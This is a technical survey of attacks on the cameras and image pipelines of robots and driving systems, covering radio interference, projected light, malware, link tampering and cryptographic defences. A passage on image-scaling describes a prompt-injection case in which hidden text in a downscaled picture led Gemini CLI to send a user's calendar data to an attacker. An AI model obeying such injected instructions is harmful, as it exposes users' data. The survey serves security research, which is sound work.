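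Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Anti-ESIA*, separated the damage from missing rows from the damage from false colours. In synthetic attacks on 495 photographs, they removed up to half of the rows, with and without the resulting strips of false colour, and gave the images to an image classifier. The false colours accounted for about 74% of the total loss in accuracy. Replacing each missing pixel with the median of its neighbours restored part of the accuracy, but helped less as more rows were removed.

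### Measurements on real cameras

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, found that signals at certain frequencies produced translucent red, green and blue bands across the picture from a CMOS sensor, without any loss of rows. The researchers think it highly likely that the signal acts on the pixels directly, but they left the exact cause to future work. They could change how densely the bands were spaced, but could not choose the value of each pixel.

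Researchers showed 93 street scenes on a screen, filmed them with a real camera with and without interference, and ran six object detectors on the images. An antenna about 5 centimetres from the camera's cable transmitted the interfering signal. The detector yolo5nu found 71.9% of the labelled objects in the clean images and 51.3% in the disturbed ones. The share for Faster R-CNN hardly changed, falling from 74.2% to 73.5%. The bands that interference causes in an image can therefore affect some detectors much more than others.

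Under attack, yolo8n reported fewer objects, both real and false. For every 100 real objects, it found only 55 or 56 instead of 75, and it reported about 13 false ones instead of 27. False reports fell proportionally more, so the share of reported objects that were really there rose from 73.6% to 81.0%. A car that brakes for what its detector reports would brake unnecessarily less often, but it would have more collisions.

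The camera in this experiment was a bare module on a cable, which is more exposed than a camera inside a finished product. In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) attacked the front camera of a Samsung phone that they had not opened or modified. A loop of copper wire, at most 3 centimetres from the phone, produced coloured vertical lines in its pictures. The phone filmed the faces of 50 people on a laptop screen, and the researchers tested seven face-recognition programs on the recordings.

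A face-recognition program accepts two pictures as the same person if they are similar enough. Fitzsimmons and Czajka set the similarity threshold so that the programs would wrongly accept between 0.1% and 5% of pairs of different people. Under interference, the programs rejected up to 100% of pairs showing the same person. Such interference would keep an owner from unlocking a phone, which is easier than making the phone accept a stranger. The researchers did not optimise the interference lines for any of these programs. They estimate that cheaper equipment would bring the total cost, including a camera, to about 400 dollars.

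### Simulated strips in traffic and in crowds

Larger studies add the strips with software, because collecting thousands of disturbed pictures with real equipment is slow and expensive. Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, swapped colour values in selected rows of 10,000 traffic photographs. They classed the attacks as mild, moderate or severe by the number of strips, based on strip counts from 300 pictures that other researchers had taken with a real camera under attack.

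The table gives results for HybridNets, a network that detects objects and marks the drivable part of the road. The object-detection score runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed objects and false detections. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true one enough.

| Attack | Colour strips | Objects, clear weather | Objects, highway | Drivable area, clear weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
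| None | 0 | 0.755 | 0.741 | 0.908 |
| Mild | 1–6 | 0.647 | 0.576 | 0.889 |
| Moderate | 7–12 | 0.439 | 0.347 | 0.842 |
| Severe | 13–20 | 0.250 | 0.208 | 0.790 |

The strips degrade object detection much more than road marking. This is probably because the road fills a large part of the picture, so plenty of it remains visible between the strips, while a single strip can cover most of a distant car. An agent that only has to stay on the road might therefore cope with strips that would be dangerous for one that has to avoid other vehicles.

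To check the simulation, Liao and colleagues compared simulated and real strips on the same 100 photographs, at three levels of severity. Statistical tests found no significant difference in how much the detectors' scores dropped. This supports using the simulation to estimate average damage, but doesn't prove that the two are equivalent. A test on a dozen or so detectors can easily miss a moderate difference. The simulated strips also had the same number and positions as the real ones, whereas an attacker with a real transmitter could not always put the strips where they wanted them.

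Single pictures also don't show how interference affects a system over time. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated interference against programs that follow many people through a video. These trackers carry a description of each person from frame to frame, so damage to one frame can affect later ones. The attack places colour strips where they disturb these descriptions most, within limits taken from earlier measurements on real cameras.

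On MOT17, a standard set of street videos, the strips lowered the overall score of the tracker MOTR from 58.6 to 42.8 out of 100. MOTR still found most of the people but lost track of their identities. Its score for finding people fell only from 49.9 to 47.9, while its score for keeping their identities apart fell from 70.4 to 39.4. In one example, it had not recovered the original identities 15 frames after the attack, or half a second at 30 frames per second. Four other trackers lost between 6 and 9 points overall.

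Bouzidi and colleagues did not attack a physical camera. Their attacker places the strips using the tracker's gradients on the frames under attack, which someone with a transmitter would not have. The calculation also takes about three seconds per frame on a powerful graphics card, and a camera delivers 90 more frames in that time. The experiment is good evidence that strips can do lasting harm to a system with memory, but a roadside attacker could not place them this well.

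### Covered pixels as an alarm

Image sensors usually have some pixels under an opaque cover along the edge. Cameras use these optically black pixels to measure electronic noise and subtract it from the picture. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to detect attacks, because radio interference can change their values but the scene cannot. In the paper's tests, the standard deviation of these values averaged 1.5 without an attack and 40.4 with one.

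The program raises an alarm when a value exceeds a threshold θ. If n is the normal noise and the attack adds δ, a row escapes detection when n + δ stays at or below θ. Let N(x) be the probability that the noise is at most x. An attack that alters r rows then escapes with probability

$$P = N(\theta - \delta)^r$$

provided that the rows behave independently. Suppose each row has a 99% chance of staying below the threshold. An attack on 100 rows would escape 37% of the time, and one on 1,000 rows about 0.004% of the time. But N(θ) is also below 1 when there is no attack, so checking more rows produces more false alarms too, and the threshold has to rise accordingly.

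Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four CMOS sensors with real radio interference, using the standard deviation of the covered pixels. A random attacked frame had a higher standard deviation than a random clean one in 98.0% to 99.6% of comparisons, depending on the sensor. With the threshold set so that misses and false alarms were equally frequent, both rates were between 0.9% and 4.2%. The check took 0.135 milliseconds per frame on a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer, which is well within the 33 milliseconds between frames.

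For the default sensor the error rate was 2.7%, which at 30 frames per second means a false alarm almost every second. Zhang and colleagues suggest suppressing these with a vote over several frames. They also calculate that the probability of an attacker escaping detection for 30 frames in a row is 0.027³⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁷. That is correct only if detection in each frame is independent of the others. In a real attack the antenna, the distance and the signal hardly change within a second, so a signal that escapes once will probably escape again.

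Most commercial sensors do not let users read the covered pixels, so the researchers covered ordinary pixels instead. They tested many attack settings, but not an attacker who searches for a signal that leaves the covered pixels unaffected. The detection method may not work on CCD sensors, where an attacker can alter individual pixels without affecting the whole row. It also cannot detect projected light or a sticker on the lens, because the covered pixels stay dark in both cases.

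In the same experiments, the researchers no longer saw any strips at a distance of 20 centimetres. In free space, doubling the distance takes about four times the power, so extending the range from 5 centimetres to 5 metres would take 10,000 times as much. A few watts would become tens of kilowatts, although a directional antenna would reduce the power needed. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier attack with a range of 10 metres, but it interrupted the charging of electric cars and involved no camera. A small transmitter hidden near the camera is more plausible than a powerful one farther away. According to Liao and colleagues, Jiang's group showed that a device the size of a credit card is enough.

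### Light and stickers on the lens

An attacker can interfere with a camera sensor without access to the electronics by sending light through the lens. *GhostImage* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2020) used lens flare to place false objects over real ones, because a projector pointed straight at the camera would block the view. When strong light enters a lens from the side, some of it bounces between the glass elements and forms faint shapes, known as ghosts, elsewhere in the picture. A projector can put an image inside a ghost, and the attacker can predict where the ghost will appear from the projector's position.

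Automatic exposure helps the attacker. The camera responds to the extra light by darkening the whole picture, and Man and colleagues measured this as

$$\gamma = \frac{I_{env}}{I + I_{env}}$$

Here I is the projector's light at the camera, I_env is the surrounding light, and γ is the fraction of the real scene's normal brightness that remains. If I and I_env are equal, the scene appears half as bright and the ghost stands out. In strong sunlight, the same projector would darken the scene much less.

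Man and colleagues tested whether a traffic-sign classifier would recognise a projected sign. It recognised 41% of the signs at 1 metre and 10% at 5 metres. When they added the same low-resolution signs to the images with software, it recognised 98% and 14%, so most of the loss at short range came from passing the signs through the projector and camera. At long range the main problem was resolution, which fell from 32 × 32 points at 1 metre to 2 × 2 at 5 metres. An attacker who knew the classifier's weights could calculate better patterns and succeed up to 100% of the time, depending on the distance.

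A sticker on the lens is a simpler method, but the attacker has to touch the camera. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed small coloured dots on transparent film. The lens cannot focus on something so close, so each dot becomes a blurred, translucent patch in the picture. Every frame gets the same patches, which makes the attack a universal perturbation. On video from a real camera, the sticker made a classifier give the attacker's chosen wrong answer about half of the time (the paper gives the average as both 49.6% and 52%).

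Later research on light attacks has concentrated on the rolling shutter. Most CMOS sensors expose their rows one after another, so a rapidly flickering light brightens some rows and leaves others dark. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of attacks on the image pipeline of autonomous vehicles, assigns 15 of its 42 security papers to the sensor and its lens. Seven of these concern the rolling shutter. Others use infrared light, or use sound to shake a movable lens and blur the picture. The review also includes an attack on the physical connection behind the camera, where an intruder can inject manipulated image data.

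Attackers can also optimise rolling-shutter stripes. Fitzsimmons and Czajka report that Sayles and colleagues used the target network's weights to design the LED light and succeeded up to 99% of the time. Liao and colleagues cite an attack in which a laser pointed at the camera changed the apparent colour of a traffic light.

### Coarse patterns and an agent's decisions

Interfering with the camera gives an attacker less control over the image than changing its pixel values directly. With an algorithm such as FGSM, an attacker can change each of the 84,672 numbers that the driving agent of Xiao and colleagues receives. Li's sticker has at most ten dots, each with two coordinates and one of ten colours, so the attacker sets at most 30 values. A projected ghost of 2 × 2 points in three colours has 12 values, each of which can only add light. With colour strips, the attacker chooses roughly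 where they begin and end, but the scene determines which false colours appear.

The individual changes can be much larger, though. In the traffic-light example, the red channel falls from 200 to 20, or by about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the 2019 experiments allowed at most 0.1. Results for small perturbations, whether calculated or random, are therefore weak evidence of how strips affect a policy. The policy's small input gives some protection, because reducing a frame from 1,944 rows to 84 averages about 23 old rows into each new one. This weakens a strip a few rows high, but a strip of a hundred rows still fills about four rows of the smaller image.

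CCD sensors come closest to giving an attacker the control over the image that attack algorithms assume. Fitzsimmons and Czajka report that Liu and colleagues attacked image classifiers and object detectors through five CCD sensors, with success rates of up to 99%. A universal perturbation, prepared in advance, would suit this kind of attack, but it would still have to be synchronized with the camera and remain effective after the image processor altered it. Robots are also more likely to carry CMOS cameras than CCD ones.

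None of these studies let a reinforcement-learning agent act on the disturbed images. They measured errors on single pictures or recorded videos, where the next frame is the same whatever the network decides. A driving agent might miss a car in one frame but still brake in the next, or one wrong turn might lead it into a situation it never met in training. Object-detector scores don't show which is more likely. Yin and colleagues steered a physical robot, but their patches never passed through its sensor. To measure how interference changes an agent's behavior, researchers would have to run a trained agent on a robot while interfering with its camera, and record where the robot goes.

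## Malware in the software that processes the images

Malware on the robot's own computer can set pixel values exactly, whereas a radio transmitter or a sticker on the lens only disturbs them roughly. The malware has write access somewhere between the camera driver (the program that receives data from the camera) and the policy's input. It doesn't change the policy or its weights.

An attacker can get a similar result with hardware. In *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022) used a device between a USB camera and an object detector to add a universal perturbation to the video. Someone has to connect the device by hand, while malware can be installed remotely.

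### How the code gets in

Several programs usually handle an image before the policy receives it, including drivers and the middleware that passes messages between a robot's components. *SoK: Security and Privacy of Foundation-Model-Powered Robots* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the Robot Operating System (ROS) as an example of middleware and cites a tampered package for SROS2, a set of security tools for ROS 2. Developers who install such a package bring the hostile code into the robot themselves.

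*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists other ways an attacker can get into the system, including malicious software updates, stolen login details and flaws in wireless connections. The researchers studied OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system with more than 10,000 active users. According to the paper, a publicly available tool lets an attacker on the same network as an OpenPilot device install malicious code on it. The researchers delivered their attack as a malicious update, which could in principle reach every car running the same software.

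In *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020), Jha, Cui and colleagues built prototype malware for Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, and tested it in a driving simulator. The malware had fewer than 500 lines of code. It used an additional 4% of the graphics processor's capacity, so monitoring the computer's load would probably not reveal it.

### Where the code changes the image

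Some agents use a network called an encoder to compress each image into a short list of numbers, or features, which the policy receives instead of pixels. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a small robot whose encoder reduced the camera image to 128 features.

The table compares five places where malware could change the data. The first four rows assume a full-HD camera and the 2019 driving agent, whose input is four colour frames of 84 × 84 pixels.

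| Data that the code changes | Values the attacker can set | What later steps do to the change |
|---|---|---|
| Raw frame | 2,073,600, one colour per pixel | The ISP mixes neighbouring pixels and filters noise, then resizing removes more detail |
| Colour frame | 6,220,800, three colours per pixel | Resizing averages the values or discards most of them |
| Resized frame | 21,168 | Little, but the frame stays in the stack for four decisions |
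| Frame stack | 84,672 | Nothing |
| Encoded features | 128 on Fan's robot | Nothing |

Many cameras contain their own ISP and send the driver a finished colour frame, so malware on the robot's computer never handles the raw frame.

Where the malware changes the data also determines which other systems get the false image. Recorders, operators' screens and other safety systems may all use the same colour frame. If the malware changes only the frame stack, the policy gets a false image while the operator's screen still shows the real road.

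Features are the easiest data to attack by trial and error because there are so few of them. Estimating the gradient takes two queries per number, so an attacker needs 256 queries for 128 features, compared with 169,344 for the full stack of images.

### What resizing removes and what it reveals

Suppose the software shrinks a full-HD frame to 84 × 84 pixels, making each new pixel the average of about 294 old ones. All 294 have a brightness of 120, and malware raises one of them to 133, a change of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rises by 13/294, or 0.04 of a level, and rounds back to 120. Even if the malware turns the pixel white, at 255, the average rises by only 135/294, or 0.46, which also rounds to 120. To raise the new pixel to 133, the malware could brighten all 294 pixels by 13 levels or turn 28 of them white.

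Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one pixel from each block of 294 and ignores the other 293. If the malware raises the copied pixel from 120 to 133, the matching pixel in the resized image is also 133. An attacker who changes only the copied pixels can therefore give the policy a completely different picture while leaving 99.7% of the full-size frame untouched.

Bicubic resizing calculates each new pixel from 16 old ones but gives them unequal weights. In one common version, when the new pixel falls in the middle of the 16, the weight is about 0.32 for each of the four central pixels and 0.004 for each corner. Raising one central pixel by 16 levels then raises the new pixel by about 5, while a plain average would raise it by 1.

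An image-scaling attack uses these differences to hide a picture that appears only after resizing. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that attackers first used the method mainly against older vision systems that required images of a fixed size. The company hid instructions in the dark areas of large pictures and tested them on current AI products. Shrinking the pictures made the text legible to the AI model, which then followed the instructions.

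The attack worked on several interfaces to Google's Gemini models, including the Gemini website and the developer platform Vertex AI. It also worked on Genspark, another AI product, and on Google Assistant on an Android phone. In a demonstration with Gemini CLI, a command-line program, the user uploaded a harmless-looking picture whose hidden text made the program send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The program did not ask the user first, because the default settings of a connected service approved such actions automatically. Vertex AI Studio showed the user a preview of the picture, but at full size, where the hidden text was not visible.

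In these attacks, the attacker supplied the image file and the product's ordinary software shrank it, so no malware was needed. It would be very hard to attack a robot this way by holding a picture in front of its camera, because the pattern has to line up with individual pixels and the lens would blur it. But malware that can reach only the full-size frame could use the method to control the shrunken image that the policy receives, while leaving the recorded video almost unchanged.

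The attack's success would depend on how the robot's software resizes images. Plain averaging gives every pixel in a block the same weight, so the attacker cannot hide a large change in a few heavily weighted pixels. Trail of Bits had to identify each product's resizing method before attacking it. The company suggests that phones and edge devices (small computers that process data near where they collect it) may be more vulnerable because they more often require a fixed image size. Black Hat Europe, a security conference, describes the company's talk *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025) as also covering other preparation steps, such as dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

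### Removing a pedestrian from the video

Malware with access to the colour frame can also replace part of the scene. Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, removed pedestrians from the video from a camera at a road junction. In the system they describe, a roadside computer detects pedestrians in the video and warns approaching vehicles. If it detects no one, it could signal to drivers that the junction is clear while someone is crossing.

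The attack locates each pedestrian with an ordinary object detector. It then finds the most recent earlier frame in which nobody stood in that place, copies the background from that frame, pastes it over the pedestrian and blends the edges. The attacker doesn't need gradients or the weights of the victim's detector.

The changes are much larger than those in most perturbation attacks, but only in small parts of the image. With YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, the paper's similarity scores correspond to a typical change of about 42 brightness levels inside the replaced areas and 2.5 levels across the whole frame. Three types of program for detecting edited images did about as well as guessing.

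| Detector and frame size | Reduction in pedestrian detections | Frames in which no pedestrian was detected |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO, 1280 × 720 | 97.6% | 94.5% |
| YOLO, 1920 × 1080 | 91.2% | 89.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, both sizes | about 87% | 71–75% |

These rates leave out frames for which the attack found no clean background, where pedestrians would remain visible. Hasan and colleagues also appear to have used the same detector to find the pedestrians and to test whether they had disappeared. A different detector might find people whom the attacker's detector had missed. The figures for Faster R-CNN were lower because it often mistook parts of the background for pedestrians. The attack replaced those parts with the same background, which the detector again mistook for pedestrians.

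The researchers assumed that the attacker had already broken into the roadside computer. They ran the attack on 191 recorded daytime frames, using a powerful data-centre graphics processor. Each frame took 74 to 172 milliseconds, well over the 33 available at 30 frames per second, and a roadside computer would probably take longer. The method also needs a fixed camera, because it copies the background from the same position in an earlier frame. On a moving car, that position soon shows a different part of the road.

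### Frames that arrive in groups

If the malware changes frames before the software groups them, the attacker also has to deal with timing. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem in programs that recognise actions in live video, for example to raise an alarm when an elderly person falls. It assumes the attacker knows the program's weights and has either installed malware or intercepted the video.

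Li and colleagues attacked a program that examined video in clips of 16 frames. They prepared a 16-frame pattern in advance, with changes of at most 10 brightness levels, and repeated it throughout the video. They designed it to hide one action without disturbing the recognition of others. But an attacker doesn't know where each clip begins. If a clip starts at the sixth frame of the pattern, all 16 frames receive the wrong part of the pattern.

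In YouTube videos of people applying lipstick, the pattern hid the action in 84% of clips when it was aligned with the clip, but in 68% on average across all possible starting points. Training a pattern for every starting point at once raised the average to 84%. For a hand sliding to the right, the same training raised the average from 52% to 85%.

Repeating a single image over every frame hid the lipstick and the sliding hand about as often as the changing pattern did, but it worked against shaking hands in 71% of clips, compared with 79%. It also disrupted the recognition of many other gestures. A fixed pattern may therefore be less useful when recognition depends heavily on movement.

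These tests used recorded clips, and no vehicle or robot acted on the results. A driving agent that combines four frames poses the same problem on a smaller scale.

### False distances in a driver-assistance system

Zhou and colleagues tested malware in OpenPilot's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. A neural network estimates the distance to that vehicle from camera images, and conventional software uses the estimate to accelerate or brake. OpenPilot is therefore not a reinforcement-learning agent, but each of its actions changes what the camera records next.

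The attack adds a faint patch to the part of the image that shows the vehicle ahead. The network then estimates that the vehicle is farther away than it is, and the car speeds up. As the car gets closer, the vehicle takes up more of the image, so the patch has to change. OpenPilot processes 20 images per second, which leaves 50 milliseconds for each. To save time, the malware moves and enlarges the previous patch and then improves it, instead of calculating a new one.

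The researchers ran 1,000 simulated drives with each version of the attack, with no emergency braking or human driver to intervene. Their optimised patch caused a collision in every drive, although it changed no pixel value by more than about 0.015, or four brightness levels. A patch of random values caused seven collisions, and a patch recalculated from scratch for each image, in at most five steps, caused 534. With random start times and durations, even the optimised patch succeeded in only 3.5% of drives.

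When Zhou and colleagues added a simulated driver and safety checks, the patch still caused a collision in 82.6% of drives. Emergency braking gave no further protection when it used the same altered images. With its own unaltered camera, it intervened in every drive, but the car still collided in 48.7% of them, often because the false distance had already brought it too close to stop. An intruder might change the image instead of the acceleration command partly because an altered image can also deceive the emergency brake.

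Processing the image after the attack did not reliably remove the patch. Strong JPEG compression or greatly reducing the number of brightness levels made the attack less successful, but at those settings the system collided even without an attack. At every setting safe enough for normal driving, the attack still succeeded in all the simulated drives. The patch covers an area of the image, so it is less fragile than a change to one pixel.

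The researchers also tested the attack on a real car, a Lexus with an OpenPilot device. While the car was parked 10 to 50 metres behind another vehicle, the attack changed the estimated distance by 16.2 metres on average. On the road, they ran two copies of the network and gave the altered images only to the copy that was not controlling the car. That copy's estimates were 15.3 metres too high on average.

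To test the attack with the altered images controlling the car, Zhou and colleagues built a model vehicle from plastic pipes, attached a picture of a car's rear to it and moved it with two remote-controlled robots. The Lexus approached from 50 metres away with its cruise speed set to 28 miles per hour. It slowed to about 5 miles per hour and followed the model when there was no attack, but during the attack it hit the model even though the emergency braking system had activated. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the collision, which is less than the 2.5 seconds the researchers gave as a driver's average reaction time.

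### Driving a track robot off course

Fan and colleagues tested a policy, trained by reinforcement learning, that drove a small real robot, the ROSMASTER R2, around an indoor track. The policy controlled the throttle and steering based on the 128 image features, the robot's forward speed and its turning rate. The features came from the encoder of a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it. The policy ran on a separate workstation, while a small computer on the robot handled the sensors and motors.

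The researchers had trained the policy with PPO-Lagrangian, which maximises reward while trying to keep a separate safety cost below a limit. The robot earned reward for driving forwards, up to a target speed, and lost reward for leaving the track. The training aimed to keep speeding to at most 5% of steps. Without an attack, the robot exceeded the speed limit in 4.2% of steps.

The attacker has no access to the policy's weights and does not send it trial observations. Instead, the attacker starts with recordings of safe driving and trains three models. A substitute policy π̂ imitates how a safe driver might act, a model f predicts the next observation, and a score ĉ is higher when an observation looks less like safe driving. At each step, the attack looks for the change δ that solves

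$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \hat{c}\Big(f\big(o_t,\, \hat{\pi}(o_t + \delta)\big)\Big)$$

where o_t is the true observation. The substitute receives the altered observation, but the prediction starts from the true one, because the attack does not move the robot itself. The attacker then sends o_t + δ to the real policy. In simulated tests, recordings of a different safe policy for the same task generally worked about as well as recordings of the victim, so keeping the victim's own recordings secret would give little protection.

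The robot drove segments of up to 300 steps, and a segment ended early if the robot left the track. The table gives the results at ε = 0.1. The cost is the percentage of the 300 steps in which the robot drove too fast, turned too fast or had already left the track.

| Perturbation | Used the policy's weights | Segments in which the robot left the track | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
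| Random noise | no | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Two simpler attacks with the substitute policy | no | 10 of 25 | 34.7% and 30.8% |
| Fan's attack with the substitute policy | no | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Fan's attack with the real policy | yes | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |

Half of the segments under the main attack lasted 93 steps or fewer. None of the five runs with random noise ended in an exit, but five is a small sample. Even if such noise drove the robot off the track 45% of the time, about one in twenty sets of five runs would have no exits. Fan and colleagues also doubled the bound to 0.2. Random noise again caused no exits in nine runs, while an attack that used the policy's weights caused an exit in all nine, so the direction of the change mattered more than its size.

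The value of 0.1 applies to features, so it is not comparable with a limit of 0.1 on pixel brightness. The researchers describe the attack as changing the whole encoded observation, which includes the robot's measured speed and turning rate. An attacker who controlled only the camera images could not change those two numbers.

Fan and colleagues assumed that an intruder had already compromised the software that processes the images, and left attacks on visual inputs to future work. An attacker who can change only pixels would have to find an image that the encoder turns into the desired features, and for some combinations of features no such image may exist. Yin and colleagues altered the pixels in a real robot's camera stream, but that robot's policy had learned from demonstrations instead of rewards. A more direct test would put malware before the encoder on the ROSMASTER robot, limit it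 to changing pixels, and record how often the robot leaves the track.

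## Images altered on the link between robot and computer

The policy that steered Fan's track robot ran on a separate workstation, so the robot's observations had to be sent there first. Many robots work this way because large networks need a powerful graphics processor, which adds weight and cost and drains the battery. Gong and colleagues describe how robots that use foundation models (very large general-purpose networks) may also depend on cloud services.

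Whether an attack on the link misleads the agent depends on where the policy runs. *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) describes humanoid robots that sense, decide and move using their own processors, while cloud services handle learning, monitoring and updates. Altering the video sent from such a robot could deceive an operator or corrupt data for later training, but the policy on board would still receive the real images.

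### Blocking, delaying, replaying and rewriting frames

An attacker who blocks the link leaves the policy without new images. A cautious design stops the robot when this happens. Otherwise, the policy keeps acting on the last frame it received. A delay is harder to notice than a blocked link because the video still moves. If a robot travels at 1 metre per second and its images arrive two seconds late, the policy responds to the view from two metres back.

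An attacker can disrupt robots without falsifying an image. Surve and colleagues report an experiment in which a single malicious program overloaded a cloud service for several robots, causing 35% of the data packets to be lost. The robots slowed to about 5 centimetres per second, and the overload led to failed missions and crashes.

In a replay, the attacker records real frames and sends them again later. To rewrite the video instead, the attacker intercepts each frame, changes its pixels and passes it on. Tekgul and Marchal measured that adding a universal perturbation takes only a few hundredths of a millisecond, but handling the video takes longer. Uncompressed full-HD video at 30 frames per second needs about 1.5 gigabits per second, so robots normally compress it. Compressed video stores many frames as differences from their neighbours, and no single number in it sets the brightness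 of one pixel, so the attacker has to decode the video, alter the frames and compress them again. The second compression may also smooth away a faint perturbation.

A robot that shrinks its frames to 84 × 84 pixels could send them uncompressed, since they need only about 5 megabits per second. An attacker on that link could then set the policy's input values directly.

### Why radio noise rarely changes the picture

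Jamming means transmitting noise strong enough to drown out the real signal. On a digital link, jamming usually removes data instead of altering it. The sender divides each image into packets and gives each packet a checksum, which is a number calculated from the packet's contents. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the packet if the results differ. With a 32-bit checksum, a randomly garbled packet passes the check about once in 4.3 billion cases.

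Packet loss can ruin the video, although it doesn't let the attacker choose pixel values. An uncompressed 84 × 84 colour frame is 21,168 bytes and needs 15 packets of up to 1,450 bytes. If 35% of packets are lost at random and the sender doesn't resend them, a complete frame arrives about once in 640 attempts (0.65¹⁵). The policy otherwise receives a picture with gaps or a frozen one.

Interference inside the camera can produce false colours because it alters the image before the robot puts it into packets with checksums. Analogue video links, which some small drones still use, have no packets or checksums, so noise on the link appears in the picture.

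Bluetooth makes jamming harder by switching among 79 channels 1,600 times a second, as *Security Vulnerabilities in Bluetooth Technology as Used in IoT* explains. Noise on one fixed channel would disturb the link only about 1.3% of the time. But switching channels does not prove who sent a packet, and neither does a checksum, because an attacker can calculate the correct one for a false packet. The attacker can show the policy a false picture only if the receiver accepts such packets as genuine.

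### Encryption, authentication and freshness

Encryption keeps an eavesdropper from watching the video, but some kinds of encryption still let an attacker change it. A stream cipher combines the image data p with a secret sequence of bits k:

$$c = p \oplus k$$

The symbol ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The receiver applies k again to recover p. If the attacker flips the bits marked by d on the way, the receiver gets

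$$(c \oplus d) \oplus k = p \oplus d$$

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 120, which is 01111000 in binary. If an attacker flips the first bit of its encrypted value, the pixel decrypts to 11111000, or 248, and changes from grey to almost white. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or the original brightness, and can adjust an ordinary checksum by flipping bits in the same way. In compressed video, such flips would mostly garble the picture.

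Authentication prevents this. The robot and the receiver share a secret key K, and the robot attaches a tag to each frame x:

$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_K(x)$$

A message authentication code (MAC) is a calculation whose result, called a tag, nobody can feasibly predict without the key. The receiver recalculates the tag and rejects the frame if it does not match the one sent. Changing even one pixel makes the old tag wrong, and a random guess at a 128-bit tag succeeds with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

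A replayed frame still passes this test. For example, suppose a robot patrols the same corridor every night and sends encrypted, authenticated video to a computer that steers it. An attacker who cannot watch the video but can see that the corridor is empty records the packets as the robot drives through. The next night, when someone is standing in the corridor, the attacker blocks the new packets and sends the recorded ones. If the key hasn't changed, the recorded packets decrypt correctly and their tags match, so the policy receives images of an empty corridor and keeps the robot moving.

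A freshness check stops the replay by including a frame number n in the tag, which becomes MAC_K(n, x). If the last accepted frame was number 900,000, the receiver rejects frame 5,000. The attacker cannot change the number without making the tag wrong. After each restart, the count must continue or the robot and receiver must agree on a new key. Otherwise, the receiver could accept old frames again.

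Frame numbers alone don't reveal a delay, because frames that all arrive two seconds late are still in order. The receiver also needs the time when the robot took each picture, for example from an authenticated timestamp and synchronised clocks.

| Attack | Encryption alone | Encryption and authentication | With frame numbers and timestamps as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the video | stops it | stops it | stops it |
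| Changing pixel values | may not stop it | stops it | stops it |
| Replaying old frames | may not stop it | may not stop it | stops it |
| Delaying frames | does not stop it | does not stop it | reveals it |
| Blocking frames | does not stop it | does not stop it | reveals it |

No cryptographic method can force a blocked packet through. The robot needs a safe response to missing images, such as slowing down and stopping.

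### Weak links on real devices

The Bluetooth survey cited by Xiao and colleagues lists several ways to get around Bluetooth's protections. Versions 2.1 and 3.0 can fall back to an older mode with no security if the other device does not support the newer mode. Some devices may use an encryption key of only one byte, which has 256 possible values.

The survey also describes how wireless security experts connected to cars that used standard passkeys such as 0000 or 1234, and the cars accepted them as a legitimate device. Using a directional antenna that extended the range to about a mile, they listened in on about ten cars in one hour and played their own audio in them over the wireless link. The audio went to people in the car and did not influence a driving policy.

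Most evidence about robot cameras concerns eavesdropping. In *Adding Salt to Pepper*, Giaretta, De Donno and Dragoni (2018) assessed the security of Pepper, SoftBank's humanoid robot. According to Surve and colleagues, the assessment showed that Pepper sent its camera video and audio over Wi-Fi without encryption, and that its programming interface did not check who was using it. An attacker could access the cameras and microphones and disable safety functions.

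ITPro's *Researchers warn against 'hackable' robots* reports a similar finding by the security company IOActive, which said that intruders could capture video from Pepper and its smaller relative NAO. The robot-security company Alias Robotics warns that an attacker between either robot and another device could read the data and also affect their integrity. This makes altered video plausible, but none of these findings demonstrates it. Surve and colleagues knew of no major publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid robot.

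### ROS 2 without its security features

ROS 2, the current version of the Robot Operating System, can connect programs on different computers. A camera program publishes images to a named topic, and every program that subscribes to that topic receives them. ROS 2's optional security features check each program's certificate, limit the topics it can use and encrypt the messages.

Without these features, an attacker on the same network can publish false images to the camera's topic without intercepting the real ones, and the policy may then receive both. If the camera and the attacker each send 30 frames per second, a stack of four frames would contain about two real and two false ones. The attacker might have to block the camera or send images much faster to control the whole stack.

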